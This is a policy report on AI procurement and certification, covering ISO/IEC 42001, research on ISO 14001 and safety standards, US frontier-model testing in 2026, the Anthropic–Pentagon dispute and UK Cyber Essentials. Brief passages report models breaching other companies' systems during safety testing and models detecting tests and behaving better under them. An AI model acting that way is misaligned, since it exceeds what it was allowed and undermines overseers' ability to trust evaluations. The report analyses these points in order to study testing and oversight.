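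Anthropic, which develops frontier models, holds a certificate too. It lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer products to a separate page. Buyers can look up the certificate in Anthropic's online trust centre or in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). Schellman issued the certificate, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*.

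If a tender asks only for "ISO/IEC 42001 certification", a bidder could satisfy it with a certificate for a different product. A better tender would ask for a certificate whose scope includes the product on offer, the team that maintains it and the place where it runs.

### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, the environmental standard launched in 1996, works in much the same way. A facility reviews its environmental practices, draws up a plan, assigns responsibilities and prepares to correct problems. Any facility can join, even one with a poor environmental record, without having to show that it has reduced pollution. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

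In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash tested whether ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, helped American facilities obey the law. They studied 3,709 major sources of air pollution, 151 of them certified by December 2001. For each, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance with clean-air rules.

Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a difference of about four days a year. After Potoski and Prakash adjusted for selection and for differences such as size and past violations, the estimated effect was much larger, at 7.7 percentage points. That is about 28 days a year, though the paper rounds it down to 25. (The raw averages need some caution. The paper also gives 11.4 percent as the average for the whole sample, which doesn't fit with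 12.5 percent for the uncertified facilities that made up 96 percent of it.)

Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Potoski and Prakash modelled which facilities joined and used that model to correct the comparison. Facilities that had complied some of the time were more likely to join than those that had always or never complied, and inspections also made joining more likely. If certification attracts facilities that are likely to fall out of compliance, a raw comparison understates its benefit. The figures imply that the 151 certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19 percent of the time without certification.

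To separate selection from treatment in this way, the model ideally needs a variable that affects whether a facility joins but doesn't otherwise affect whether it complies. Potoski and Prakash used emissions, reasoning that air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than a quantity of pollution. This is plausible but not certain, because a facility that emits more may have more regulated equipment that can fail. They report that the result doesn't depend on using emissions, but without that variable the correction relies on a statistical assumption about unobserved factors. They also had no data on other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, which may explain part of the effect.

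In a second paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash measured emissions rather than compliance. They found that, among more than 3,000 facilities, the certified ones reduced emissions more than the others, again after adjusting for selection. Other results are more mixed. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment and found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10 percent of sites that released the most, and did not reduce off-site releases. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, warn that the usual corrections for selection may not be sufficient.

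### Whether the certificate or the system does the work

A factory can run an environmental management system without having it certified, so King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, studied systems and certification separately. They used American factories' reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register, between 1994 and 2001. They counted a factory as having a working system if its reports mentioned waste-saving changes that came from sources such as internal audits or a formal employee suggestion scheme. They then checked whether the factory's waste fell relative to the amount predicted from its size and industry, comparing each factory with its own earlier record to remove any lasting differences between factories.

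King and colleagues found that factories with a working management system improved the following year. They detected no improvement associated with certification, but they caution that most certificates were too recent to rule one out. They see no conflict with the results of Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate having a system from certifying it.

If companies build a management system in order to get the certificate, the seal causes the resulting improvement, even though the audit itself adds nothing. If they already had the system, the seal's only effect is that buyers learn about it. King and colleagues could not determine which was more common, so the case for a seal is harder to judge.

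They did find that factories with worse records than others in their industry were more likely to certify. This is the opposite of Spence's model, in which better performers use the signal to stand out. A buyer who took ISO 14001 as a sign of a cleaner factory would have been wrong on average. The poor performers may have wanted to show customers that they were working on the problem, and Ford, GM and Toyota had all announced that they would prefer certified facilities. Certification was also more common where buyers were far away and so less able to inspect the factory themselves.

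Certified sites can also differ greatly from one another. Aravind and Christmann compared sites by how seriously they had implemented ISO 14001. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that companies that had invested little time or money in maintaining their systems had environmental results statistically no different from those of companies that had never adopted the standard. Sites that implemented it well did better than uncertified ones, but certified sites as a whole did not. Enough sites complied only on paper to cancel out the average benefit, and a buyer who saw only the certificate couldn't tell the two kinds of site apart.

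Some American state laws give better evidence that planning can change behaviour, because they were mandatory and so the results can't be due to better plants volunteering. In the 1990s, 14 states required plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* uses data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those under such laws with the rest, and finds that the laws improved plants' environmental performance. The 14 states may have differed from the others in some other way, but the finding makes it less likely that management systems are only paperwork.

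### OHSAS 18001, ISO 9001 and injuries

The most encouraging results concern OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety that later became the basis for ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to BSI, the study covered roughly 300 certified establishments.

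The study found that establishments that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. It also estimated that certification then reduced total cases by 20 percent, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24 percent.

Viswanathan and colleagues got these estimates by matching certified establishments with similar uncertified ones and comparing how both changed over time. Suppose a certified factory and its match each start with 10 cases a year. The match falls to 8.75 because workplaces are becoming safer in general, and the certified factory falls to 7. The estimated effect of certification is the 20 percent difference between 8.75 and 7, not the whole drop from 10.

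The comparison can still mislead if something else changed at the same time. A factory might appoint a new safety manager who gets it certified and also replaces its worst machines. Injuries would then fall because of the new machines, but the fall would look like an effect of certification. Companies in the study chose whether to certify, so BSI, which has an interest as a certifier, overstates the result when it says the research was able to "conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits organisations.

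Viswanathan and colleagues had unusually good data, though, because the federal survey goes to nearly 230,000 individual establishments a year, so they could look at the sites that held the certificate. Some earlier studies had figures only for whole companies that were only partly certified, according to *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from LRQA, another certifier. An AI study would face the same difficulty with companies like Salesforce, whose certificates name particular products.

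Other research on workplace standards has mixed results. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges and found that safety improved by more than expected after certification, especially where operations were complex and a fault in one part could quickly affect others. Among six companies in Iran, three of them certified, injuries were not reliably lower in the certified years, though six companies are too few to settle much. ISO 9001 is a quality standard that isn't aimed at safety, and its effect on injuries seems faint. Among California employers that adopted it, injury rates declined slightly but total injury costs did not.

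### Applying these results to AI

A management system could help AI companies find problems they have overlooked, as ISO 14001 seems to have done for factories. A chatbot vendor, for example, may never have thought about Spanish speakers. Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 worked partly because some facilities broke rules out of ignorance, and the standard made them look for the causes. They also suspect that outside audits discouraged deliberate shirking, which depends on auditors knowing what to look for.

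The facilities in Potoski and Prakash's study faced detailed air rules, government inspections and fines, and the management system helped them comply. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would still work if the law were weaker. An AI supplier often has no comparable rule to comply with, so its management system helps it pursue goals it has set for itself, which may be modest.

Measuring the benefit would also be harder, mainly because AI companies may not report the same things. Certified and uncertified companies reported the same kinds of pollution and injury data in the same form, though the sources varied. Regulators decided whether a facility was complying with clean-air rules, while factories reported their own toxic waste and employers supply the injury figures. AI companies count their own failures, and two chatbot vendors may have no measure in common, because one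 logs every wrong answer it finds and the other only counts complaints.

Many AI harms also happen out of the supplier's sight. Unlike a worker injured on the factory floor, a resident who gets a wrong answer about benefits is at home and may never learn that it was wrong. Research on ISO 14001 gives some reason to think that visibility matters. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, compared countries between 1991 and 2005. They expected a stronger effect on air pollution than on water pollution because companies and regulators pay more attention to pollution they can see. Each 1 percent rise in certification was associated with a fall of about 0.064 percent in sulphur dioxide, so doubling the number of certificates would correspond to a fall of about 4 percent. They found no significant effect on water pollution, but they had data for only 72 countries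 instead of 138, which made a small effect harder to detect.

The most serious AI failures may be too rare for studies like these to detect whether certification prevents them. Suppose 300 uncertified factories average 12 injuries each per year, or 3,600 in total. If certification prevents 20 percent of injuries, 300 similar certified factories would have 2,880. That difference of 720 is about nine times what chance would typically produce. If an uncertified AI supplier has a serious incident once in 50 years, 300 of them would have 6 a year, and the same 20 percent benefit would mean 4.8 a year among 300 certified suppliers. It would take about 30 years for the difference to reach even twice the typical effect of chance, and no AI product will stay the same for that long.

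A good management system can make a supplier look worse on paper. Suppose an uncertified supplier's product causes 100 harmful errors a year and the supplier notices 30 of them. A certified rival's product causes 80, but the rival monitors it better and notices 60. The official record would show twice as many errors for the certified supplier, although its product caused fewer. This is a realistic worry, because some of the hacking incidents behind California's plans went unnoticed for months. Putting the same questions to every supplier's chatbot would avoid the problem, because the count would no longer depend on what each supplier noticed.

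Research on ISO 14001 also took a long time. The standard appeared in October 1996, and Potoski and Prakash published their paper in April 2005, using compliance data from 2000 and 2001. At the same pace, a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 would use data from about 2027 and 2028 and appear in mid-2032. A government that wanted evidence sooner could start recording faults now in the AI products it buys, while many of its suppliers are still uncertified.

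## Government testing of frontier models in the United States

The US government tests how some AI models behave, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only describes how a company works. President Donald Trump set up a new testing process in an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order concerns how good a model is at hacking, and developers that take part get no certificate and no promised advantage in bidding for federal contracts. The government has used its buying power more forcefully for other purposes. It can cancel contracts over politically biased AI, and the Pentagon has excluded a developer that refused to drop limits on the use of its models.

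### The early-access order

Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for three steps:

1. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides by comparing the model's cyber capabilities with a threshold on a classified benchmark.
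2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so a public launch could be much later. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

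The order covers very little of what a public buyer would want to know. It would not cover a benefits chatbot that gives thousands of wrong answers unless the model behind it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security concerns such as cyberattacks.

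Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it on 4 August. The White House did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

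Critics told Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026) that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, act as assessors. The government could also publish what the tests cover and the threshold while keeping the questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to do well on them.

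### Why developers agree to early access

Within days of the order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic praised the order. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Tillipman (2026) argues that they did so partly because the government is their customer. The leading developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more, and they had just seen the Pentagon act against a supplier that rejected its terms. Agencies can reward developers that take part without a new law, by making participation an entry condition or giving participants a better technical rating.

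Tillipman also mentions two more conventional motives. Developers expected to help write the framework, and agreeing to a voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one. The first motive looks weaker in hindsight, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details on the day of the August briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The wish to avoid a compulsory scheme is more convincing. Some opponents of the draft order feared it would become a licensing system, and the final version cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

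The customer argument is plausible, but how much it explains is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commerce Department evaluate their models since 2024, long before the Pentagon dispute, so they evidently had some reason to volunteer without that threat. They may already have been hoping for contracts, though government work appears to be a small part of both companies' revenue.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave developers a stronger reason to cooperate by applying export controls to Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default, and it got permission for a broad launch in July.

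Officials had a serious concern, because Anthropic itself had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the lack of public rules and of any clear role for Congress or the courts.

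A government that can delay a launch threatens a developer's sales to all its customers, not just to public agencies. That threat probably explains more of the cooperation since June than procurement does. One test would be whether developers without federal contracts take part as readily as those with them, but this is difficult to check while the framework is secret.

### No certificate, but perhaps a credential

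A covered model is one found to be good enough at hacking to need special handling. It has not passed a safety test, so Tillipman calls the designation a risk label and not a seal of approval. A powerful model with poor safeguards could get the designation, while a harmless but weak model never would.

The order gives no procurement preference for the designation or for taking part, so the rewards are less direct. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* (2026) describes having a say in choosing trusted partners as a meaningful advantage. The order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help public bodies and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which could lead to sales.

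Tillipman expects agencies to treat participation as a credential anyway, because most of them can't assess a frontier model themselves. Something similar happened after Congress required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document compliance, and private buyers then began asking for the same documents. The Commerce Department already has some links to federal purchasing. Its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed in March 2026 to support the platform agencies use to try out AI. In July, the department's chief technology officer said another Commerce office could become an "evaluative front end" for federal buyers, according to *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026).

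CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, but officials reportedly told it to stop publishing about them while the administration implemented the order. Buyers might therefore learn that a model had been tested but not how well it did, which would make participation a poor credential.

In late September, six developers also signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

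### Purchasing rules on political bias

Federal rules on biased AI have much clearer consequences for contracts. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for the frontier models the government buys to reflect "objective truth" and not "top-down ideological bias", according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", alongside the plan, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House budget office then issued memorandum M-26-04, with instructions for agencies on applying "Unbiased AI Principles".

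Trump's stated reason was that the government should not buy AI "infused with partisan bias", CIO Dive reported. This is a reasonable concern for a buyer, because an official who asks a model to summarise the evidence on a policy needs to know that it hasn't left out the studies favouring one side.

Tillipman describes how the Department of Energy put the principles into its contracts. The department treats compliance as "material" to whether a supplier can win a contract and get paid, and it can terminate a supplier's contract if it doesn't comply. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level, so a model developer might have to follow it without dealing with the government directly. A contractor that falsely claims to comply may be liable under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government.

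California's planned attestations lack this kind of penalty. But a statement can be false only if it has a definite meaning, and "objective truth" often doesn't. An agency can check a model's answers to 500 factual questions, but it can't check in the same way whether the model is right that a tax plan is fair. For questions like that, it could swap the names of the two parties and count how often the model's judgment changes. Without an agreed test of this kind, the safest course for a supplier is to guess what current officials would dislike.

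Critics worry that officials will exploit the vagueness of the criteria. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding control over what models say as a condition of release, though it presents this as a danger, not as something that has happened. The same worry applies to any government that enforces broad criteria in private.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

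The Pentagon has used its buying power to press Anthropic to drop limits on how customers may use its models. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February the company refused, keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These details come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

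Hegseth then wrote on social media that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). By April, the restrictions in force were narrower. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude, Anthropic's model, in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that civilian agencies could keep buying it.

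The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under one of the laws. In August, she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

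The other case concerns a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, although it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering all its options, including further review.

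The government's argument is about reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not carry out national-security tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. A military that has built a system around a model can't easily replace it during an operation, and the supplier can change the model in ways the customer might not notice. The Pentagon's demand also implied that the law, not a vendor's terms, should decide what the military may do with AI.

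The strongest point against the government is the California court's finding that it was punishing criticism. If the government only doubted that Claude would work when needed, it could have bought from another developer without trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. The two rulings rest on different laws, so one does not cancel the other. Anthropic says it is confident in its position.

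The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms and to what the company might do in future. The designation did not depend on Claude failing a test, so a safety seal would have been little help to Anthropic. Other developers have learned that they can lose contracts by refusing a use they consider dangerous. Public buying power is therefore an uncertain way to promote safety, because the officials who control it may want suppliers to remove a safeguard.

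### What a model test can establish

A government that wanted to certify a model would need to test how the model behaves as well as what it can do. Nolan reported that in August 2026 Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A hacking benchmark can show that a model can carry out such a breach, but not how likely it is to attempt one during ordinary work for a customer.

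Tests also cover very few of the situations that arise when a model is in use. Suppose an assessor tries 3,000 times to make a benefits chatbot reveal another resident's details, and it never does. When n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In this case, the upper limit is about 1 in 1,000. If people make 20,000 such attempts a year, about 20 could succeed at that rate. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

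Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. With 30 languages and 100 topics, 3,000 tests cover each combination only once. Real attackers also don't choose their prompts at random, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it. Some models can also detect signs that they are being tested, and may then behave better than in ordinary use.

The product may change after the tests. A chatbot's behaviour depends on the model and on the vendor's standing instructions, its filters, the documents it searches and the tools it can operate. A vendor can change most of these in an afternoon without giving the product a new version number. For example, a chatbot with no access to residents' case files can't leak them, but it may do so if the vendor later connects it to those files to make it more helpful.

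### How much outside assessors can see

An assessor that can only send questions to a model will miss a lot. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An outsider testing the model would not have seen those internal warnings.

A developer might let assessors work inside the company and give up any veto over their reports. It might still limit them to an agreed scope and keep the right to redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

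These terms would be far better than letting the developer approve the conclusions, and they would give a certifier much more information than the AI FactSheet does. Redactions are acceptable in a certificate if readers can see where something is missing and roughly what it concerns. An agreed scope is also workable if the certificate states it. Otherwise a buyer could assume that assessors examined the whole company when they looked at only one safeguard.

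Delays are more of a problem for procurement. If a tender closes in 30 days and the developer persuades the assessor to withhold a bad finding for 60, officials will choose a supplier based on an outdated certificate. The certifier could avoid this by suspending the certificate immediately and explaining why later.

Before testers with access to a model can certify it, someone has to set a standard that the model can fail. Tillipman suggests publishing a common method, accrediting outside assessors to apply it, and keeping only the classified threat details secret.

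### A certificate for one version

A certificate is easier to write for one product with one use than for a frontier model with many uses. Suppose a state wants to certify BenefitGuide 3.2, an invented chatbot that answers questions about public benefits. The state requires assessors to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of answers in each language are wrong. The certificate might contain the following.

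| Part | What the certificate could truthfully state |
|---|---|
| Product | BenefitGuide 3.2 with instruction set 14, the state's benefit rules of 1 March 2027, and the privacy filter on |
| Test | Between 1 and 20 March 2027, assessors asked 2,000 questions in English and 2,000 in Spanish, chosen at random from residents' past questions |
| Accuracy | 70 answers were wrong in English (3.5 percent) and 76 in Spanish (3.8 percent); the true rates are probably between 2.8 and 4.4 percent and between 3.0 and 4.7 percent |
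| Privacy | None of 3,000 attempts to obtain another resident's details succeeded |
| Access | Assessors tested the copy that residents use and read the vendor's test records, but did not see the underlying model's training data |
| Outside the scope | Other languages, telephone calls, and conversations longer than ten messages |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |

The chatbot passes because both ranges lie below 5 percent. It could not truthfully be certified as "safe", "secure" or "unbiased", or even as equally accurate in English and Spanish, since its true error rate in Spanish could plausibly be 1.5 percentage points higher than in English, or almost 1 point lower.

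The test results will remain an accurate record of March 2027, but the buyer's reason to believe that the chatbot still performs that way will expire. In this example, the state will introduce new eligibility rules on 1 July, and answers that were right in March will then be wrong even if nobody has changed the software. A fixed one-year term would be easier to administer, but for at least half that time the certificate would describe answers to outdated questions.

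Some events should void the certificate before June:

- The vendor replaces the underlying model, or the company that supplies it does.
- The vendor rewrites the instructions, turns off the privacy filter or connects the chatbot to case files.
- Assessors discover that the vendor trained the chatbot on the test questions or gave them a different copy from the one residents use.

Cheating on the test should also bring a penalty, because the certificate was never valid. A serious complaint, such as a resident receiving someone else's address, should only suspend the certificate while assessors investigate.

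If every small correction voided the certificate, the vendor would have a reason to leave known errors in place. The state could allow minor changes to the instructions if the chatbot passes a shorter test on 400 new questions in each language, with no more than 24 wrong answers. In Spanish, a chatbot whose error rate was still 3.8 percent would fail about once in 100 tries, and one whose rate had risen to 9 percent would pass about once in 50. The short test would usually miss a rise to 5 percent, so the vendor would still need the full test before renewal.

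The vendor also has to know when the product has changed. If it rents the underlying model from a frontier developer, the developer may update the model without telling the vendor. The vendor would need a contract that fixes the model version until the end of June, or at least guarantees enough notice to repeat the tests before residents start using the new version.

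## Cybersecurity certificates required for British and American contracts

Governments have required security certificates from suppliers for much longer than they have required AI seals. Britain has required one for some central government contracts since 2014. The Pentagon at first let contractors assess their own security, found that many did so incorrectly, and has since been trying to introduce outside assessment.

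### Five controls and two levels

The British scheme, Cyber Essentials, covers common attacks from the internet by people using widely available tools. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cybersecurity agency, compares such an attacker to a thief trying a front door to see whether it is unlocked. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from a consultancy, lists the scheme's five controls:

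- firewalls that expose only necessary services to the internet
- computers that run only the services they need
- user accounts only for authorised people, with access only to what their work requires
- protection against malware
- prompt installation of fixes for known flaws

At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, a company fills in an online questionnaire, gets it signed off at board level and supplies supporting documents. An outside assessor reviews them and decides whether the company passes. This process, officially known as a verified self-assessment, falls between an attestation and a full certification because the assessor relies mostly on what the company has written. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the certifier also tests a sample of the company's systems. Certificates at both levels last a year.

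The 2014 rule made certification compulsory for certain central government contracts, such as those that involve handling personal information or supplying some kinds of IT. The current version, the UK government's *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme*, accepts either level of certification and requires the supplier to renew it every year until the contract ends. A supplier without a certificate can instead show that it has equivalent controls, so the requirement is less strict than Dubai's. GCA, a government buying agency, says the new version reflects changes in procurement law and does not change the policy.

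The vendor of a benefits chatbot would probably need Cyber Essentials, since the chatbot handles residents' personal information, but the certificate would cover only the vendor's computers and accounts.

### Who gets certified, and why

Certifiers awarded 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to 30 June 2026, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that this was a record. But the total counts Plus holders twice, because a company must pass the basic level first. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a security company's analysis of government data, therefore uses the 46,245 basic certificates, of which 15,185 led to Plus.

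CyberSmart estimates that 52 percent of employers with at least 250 staff hold a certificate, compared with 24 percent of medium-sized firms, 7 percent of small firms and 1.4 percent of those with fewer than ten staff. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because CyberSmart divides all certificates by the number of private businesses, but charities and public bodies also hold certificates, and some companies hold several.

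Estimates of how much of this is due to government contracts vary with the question asked. In DSIT's survey from late 2023, 35 percent of certificate holders said their main reason for first joining was that government contracts required it. Companies also give a reason each time they apply, and in the year to June 2026 they cited a government contract for 5,291 of 46,147 certificates, or 11 percent, and a commercial contract for another 12 percent. (The total differs slightly from the one above because the quarterly figures were revised.)

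The two figures are compatible because most applications are renewals. A company that joined to win a government contract may now renew to give its customers confidence, the most common reason, at 40 percent. That would resemble the spillover that Simcoe and Toffel found for green buildings. But the data don't follow individual companies, so the explanation may instead be that newer members never wanted government work. Certificates for government contracts grew by 22 percent between the year to June 2024 and the year to June 2026, while all certificates grew by 40 percent.

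Private demand for Cyber Essentials may grow further. More than 230 businesses have signed the British government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to requiring the certificate from their suppliers, at least where the risk justifies it.

### Do the controls stop attacks?

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues with funding from the British government, tested the controls against known software flaws. It used a random sample of 200 of the 10,488 vulnerabilities that a public database had recorded over two years. It then examined four small and medium-sized firms in detail: a finance company, a specialist scientific business, a web developer and a hotel.

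The researchers reviewed the firms' networks and settings, interviewed staff and worked out which of the 200 vulnerabilities applied to each firm. Two researchers then judged independently whether the five controls would stop an attacker from exploiting those vulnerabilities. They didn't attack the systems because doing so could have disrupted the firms' work.

Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would fully mitigate 95 of these (69 percent), partly mitigate 40 (29 percent) and do nothing about the other 2. DSIT's evaluation quotes 99 percent from an earlier report on the same research, but that figure includes the partly mitigated vulnerabilities.

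Such and colleagues compared each firm without the controls to a hypothetical version of the same firm with them, and had no comparison group of real firms. Their result is good evidence that the controls work against this kind of flaw when a firm applies them almost perfectly. They acknowledge that certified firms may not apply them that well, and they left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks.

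For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, the firm's protection depended on a software maker releasing a fix. This dependence matters more if AI helps attackers find flaws before anyone has fixed them, because a firm can follow all five controls and still have no fix to install.

The later study *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reconstructs 45 incidents, including some ransomware attacks, from a security company's files to see where the controls could have helped. The controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once an attacker was inside, firms also needed measures that the scheme doesn't require, such as backups and monitoring. Since all 45 cases were breaches, the study can't show how often the controls succeed.

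### Do certified firms apply them?

There is much less evidence on whether firms with the certificate have the five controls. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 student dissertation from the University of Strathclyde, cites high-profile attacks on organisations that held Cyber Essentials at the time. These attacks show that the certificate doesn't guarantee protection, but some would happen even under a very good scheme. A certificate also doesn't have to cover the whole organisation, so those attacked may have had the controls in only some parts.

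Every company that applies for Plus has already passed the basic level, so the share that fails its first Plus test would give some idea of how often companies' own answers are wrong. Wrong answers could be more common among companies that never apply for Plus, since they may be less careful. Neither the government nor IASME, the company that runs the scheme, appears to publish the failure rate for first Plus tests.

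For its evaluation, DSIT surveyed 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 percent said they met only some of Cyber Essentials' five controls. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a company can have a certified process for managing security and still lack some basic protections. A buyer who relies on ISO/IEC 42001 for AI should expect similar gaps.

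### Does certification reduce attacks?

The 2024 evaluation of the scheme's impact mostly measured opinions. The consultants surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. They weighted the second group to resemble the first in organisation size and UK location, but did no detailed matching. Only 6 percent of the uncertified organisations they telephoned took part.

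The consultants considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, which would have been a better design, but chose the comparison survey partly because it was quicker. They also decided against counting attacks, which may be rare and which companies may not disclose.

Among certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own understanding of cybersecurity. The evaluation attributes this to overconfidence, which may be right, because some certified firms said the process had exposed weaknesses they hadn't known about. But certificate holders can be overconfident too. They thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate, which suggests a selection effect.

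The most quoted evidence comes from insurance. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech from October 2024, a minister said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92 percent less likely to make a claim than those without it. *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, a UK government press release from February 2026, says that certified organisations made 92 percent fewer claims "last year" and that this proves the scheme works. The press release may be repeating the older figure, since two different years are unlikely to produce the same number.

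Neither statement gives the number of claims, the size of the two groups or the method. An earlier figure of 80 percent, based on claims from 2022, has a clearer comparison group. According to DSIT's evaluation, it compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that have the same insurance policy.

A gap of 92 percent means that uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often. Certification and selection probably both contribute, because either explanation alone seems too extreme. To explain the whole gap, certification would have to prevent more than nine in ten claims, including any that began with phishing or other attacks that Such and colleagues didn't test, while selection would require uncertified organisations to be 12.5 times as risky to begin with.

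How companies get insured could also explain part of the gap. Small companies can get free cover of up to £25,000 when the whole organisation becomes certified, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. They have to opt in, but may later forget about the free policy or decide that a small claim isn't worth the trouble. Companies that buy cover themselves may do so because they expect problems.

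NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes how the wealth manager St. James's Place required Plus across its network of partner firms and reported about 80 percent fewer security incidents. Because the company required the certificate, the fall can't be due only to safer partners choosing to get certified. But there is no comparison group, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time. Only 8 percent of certificate holders in DSIT's survey had seen incidents fall since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers' risk, and 57 percent found it too hard to judge.

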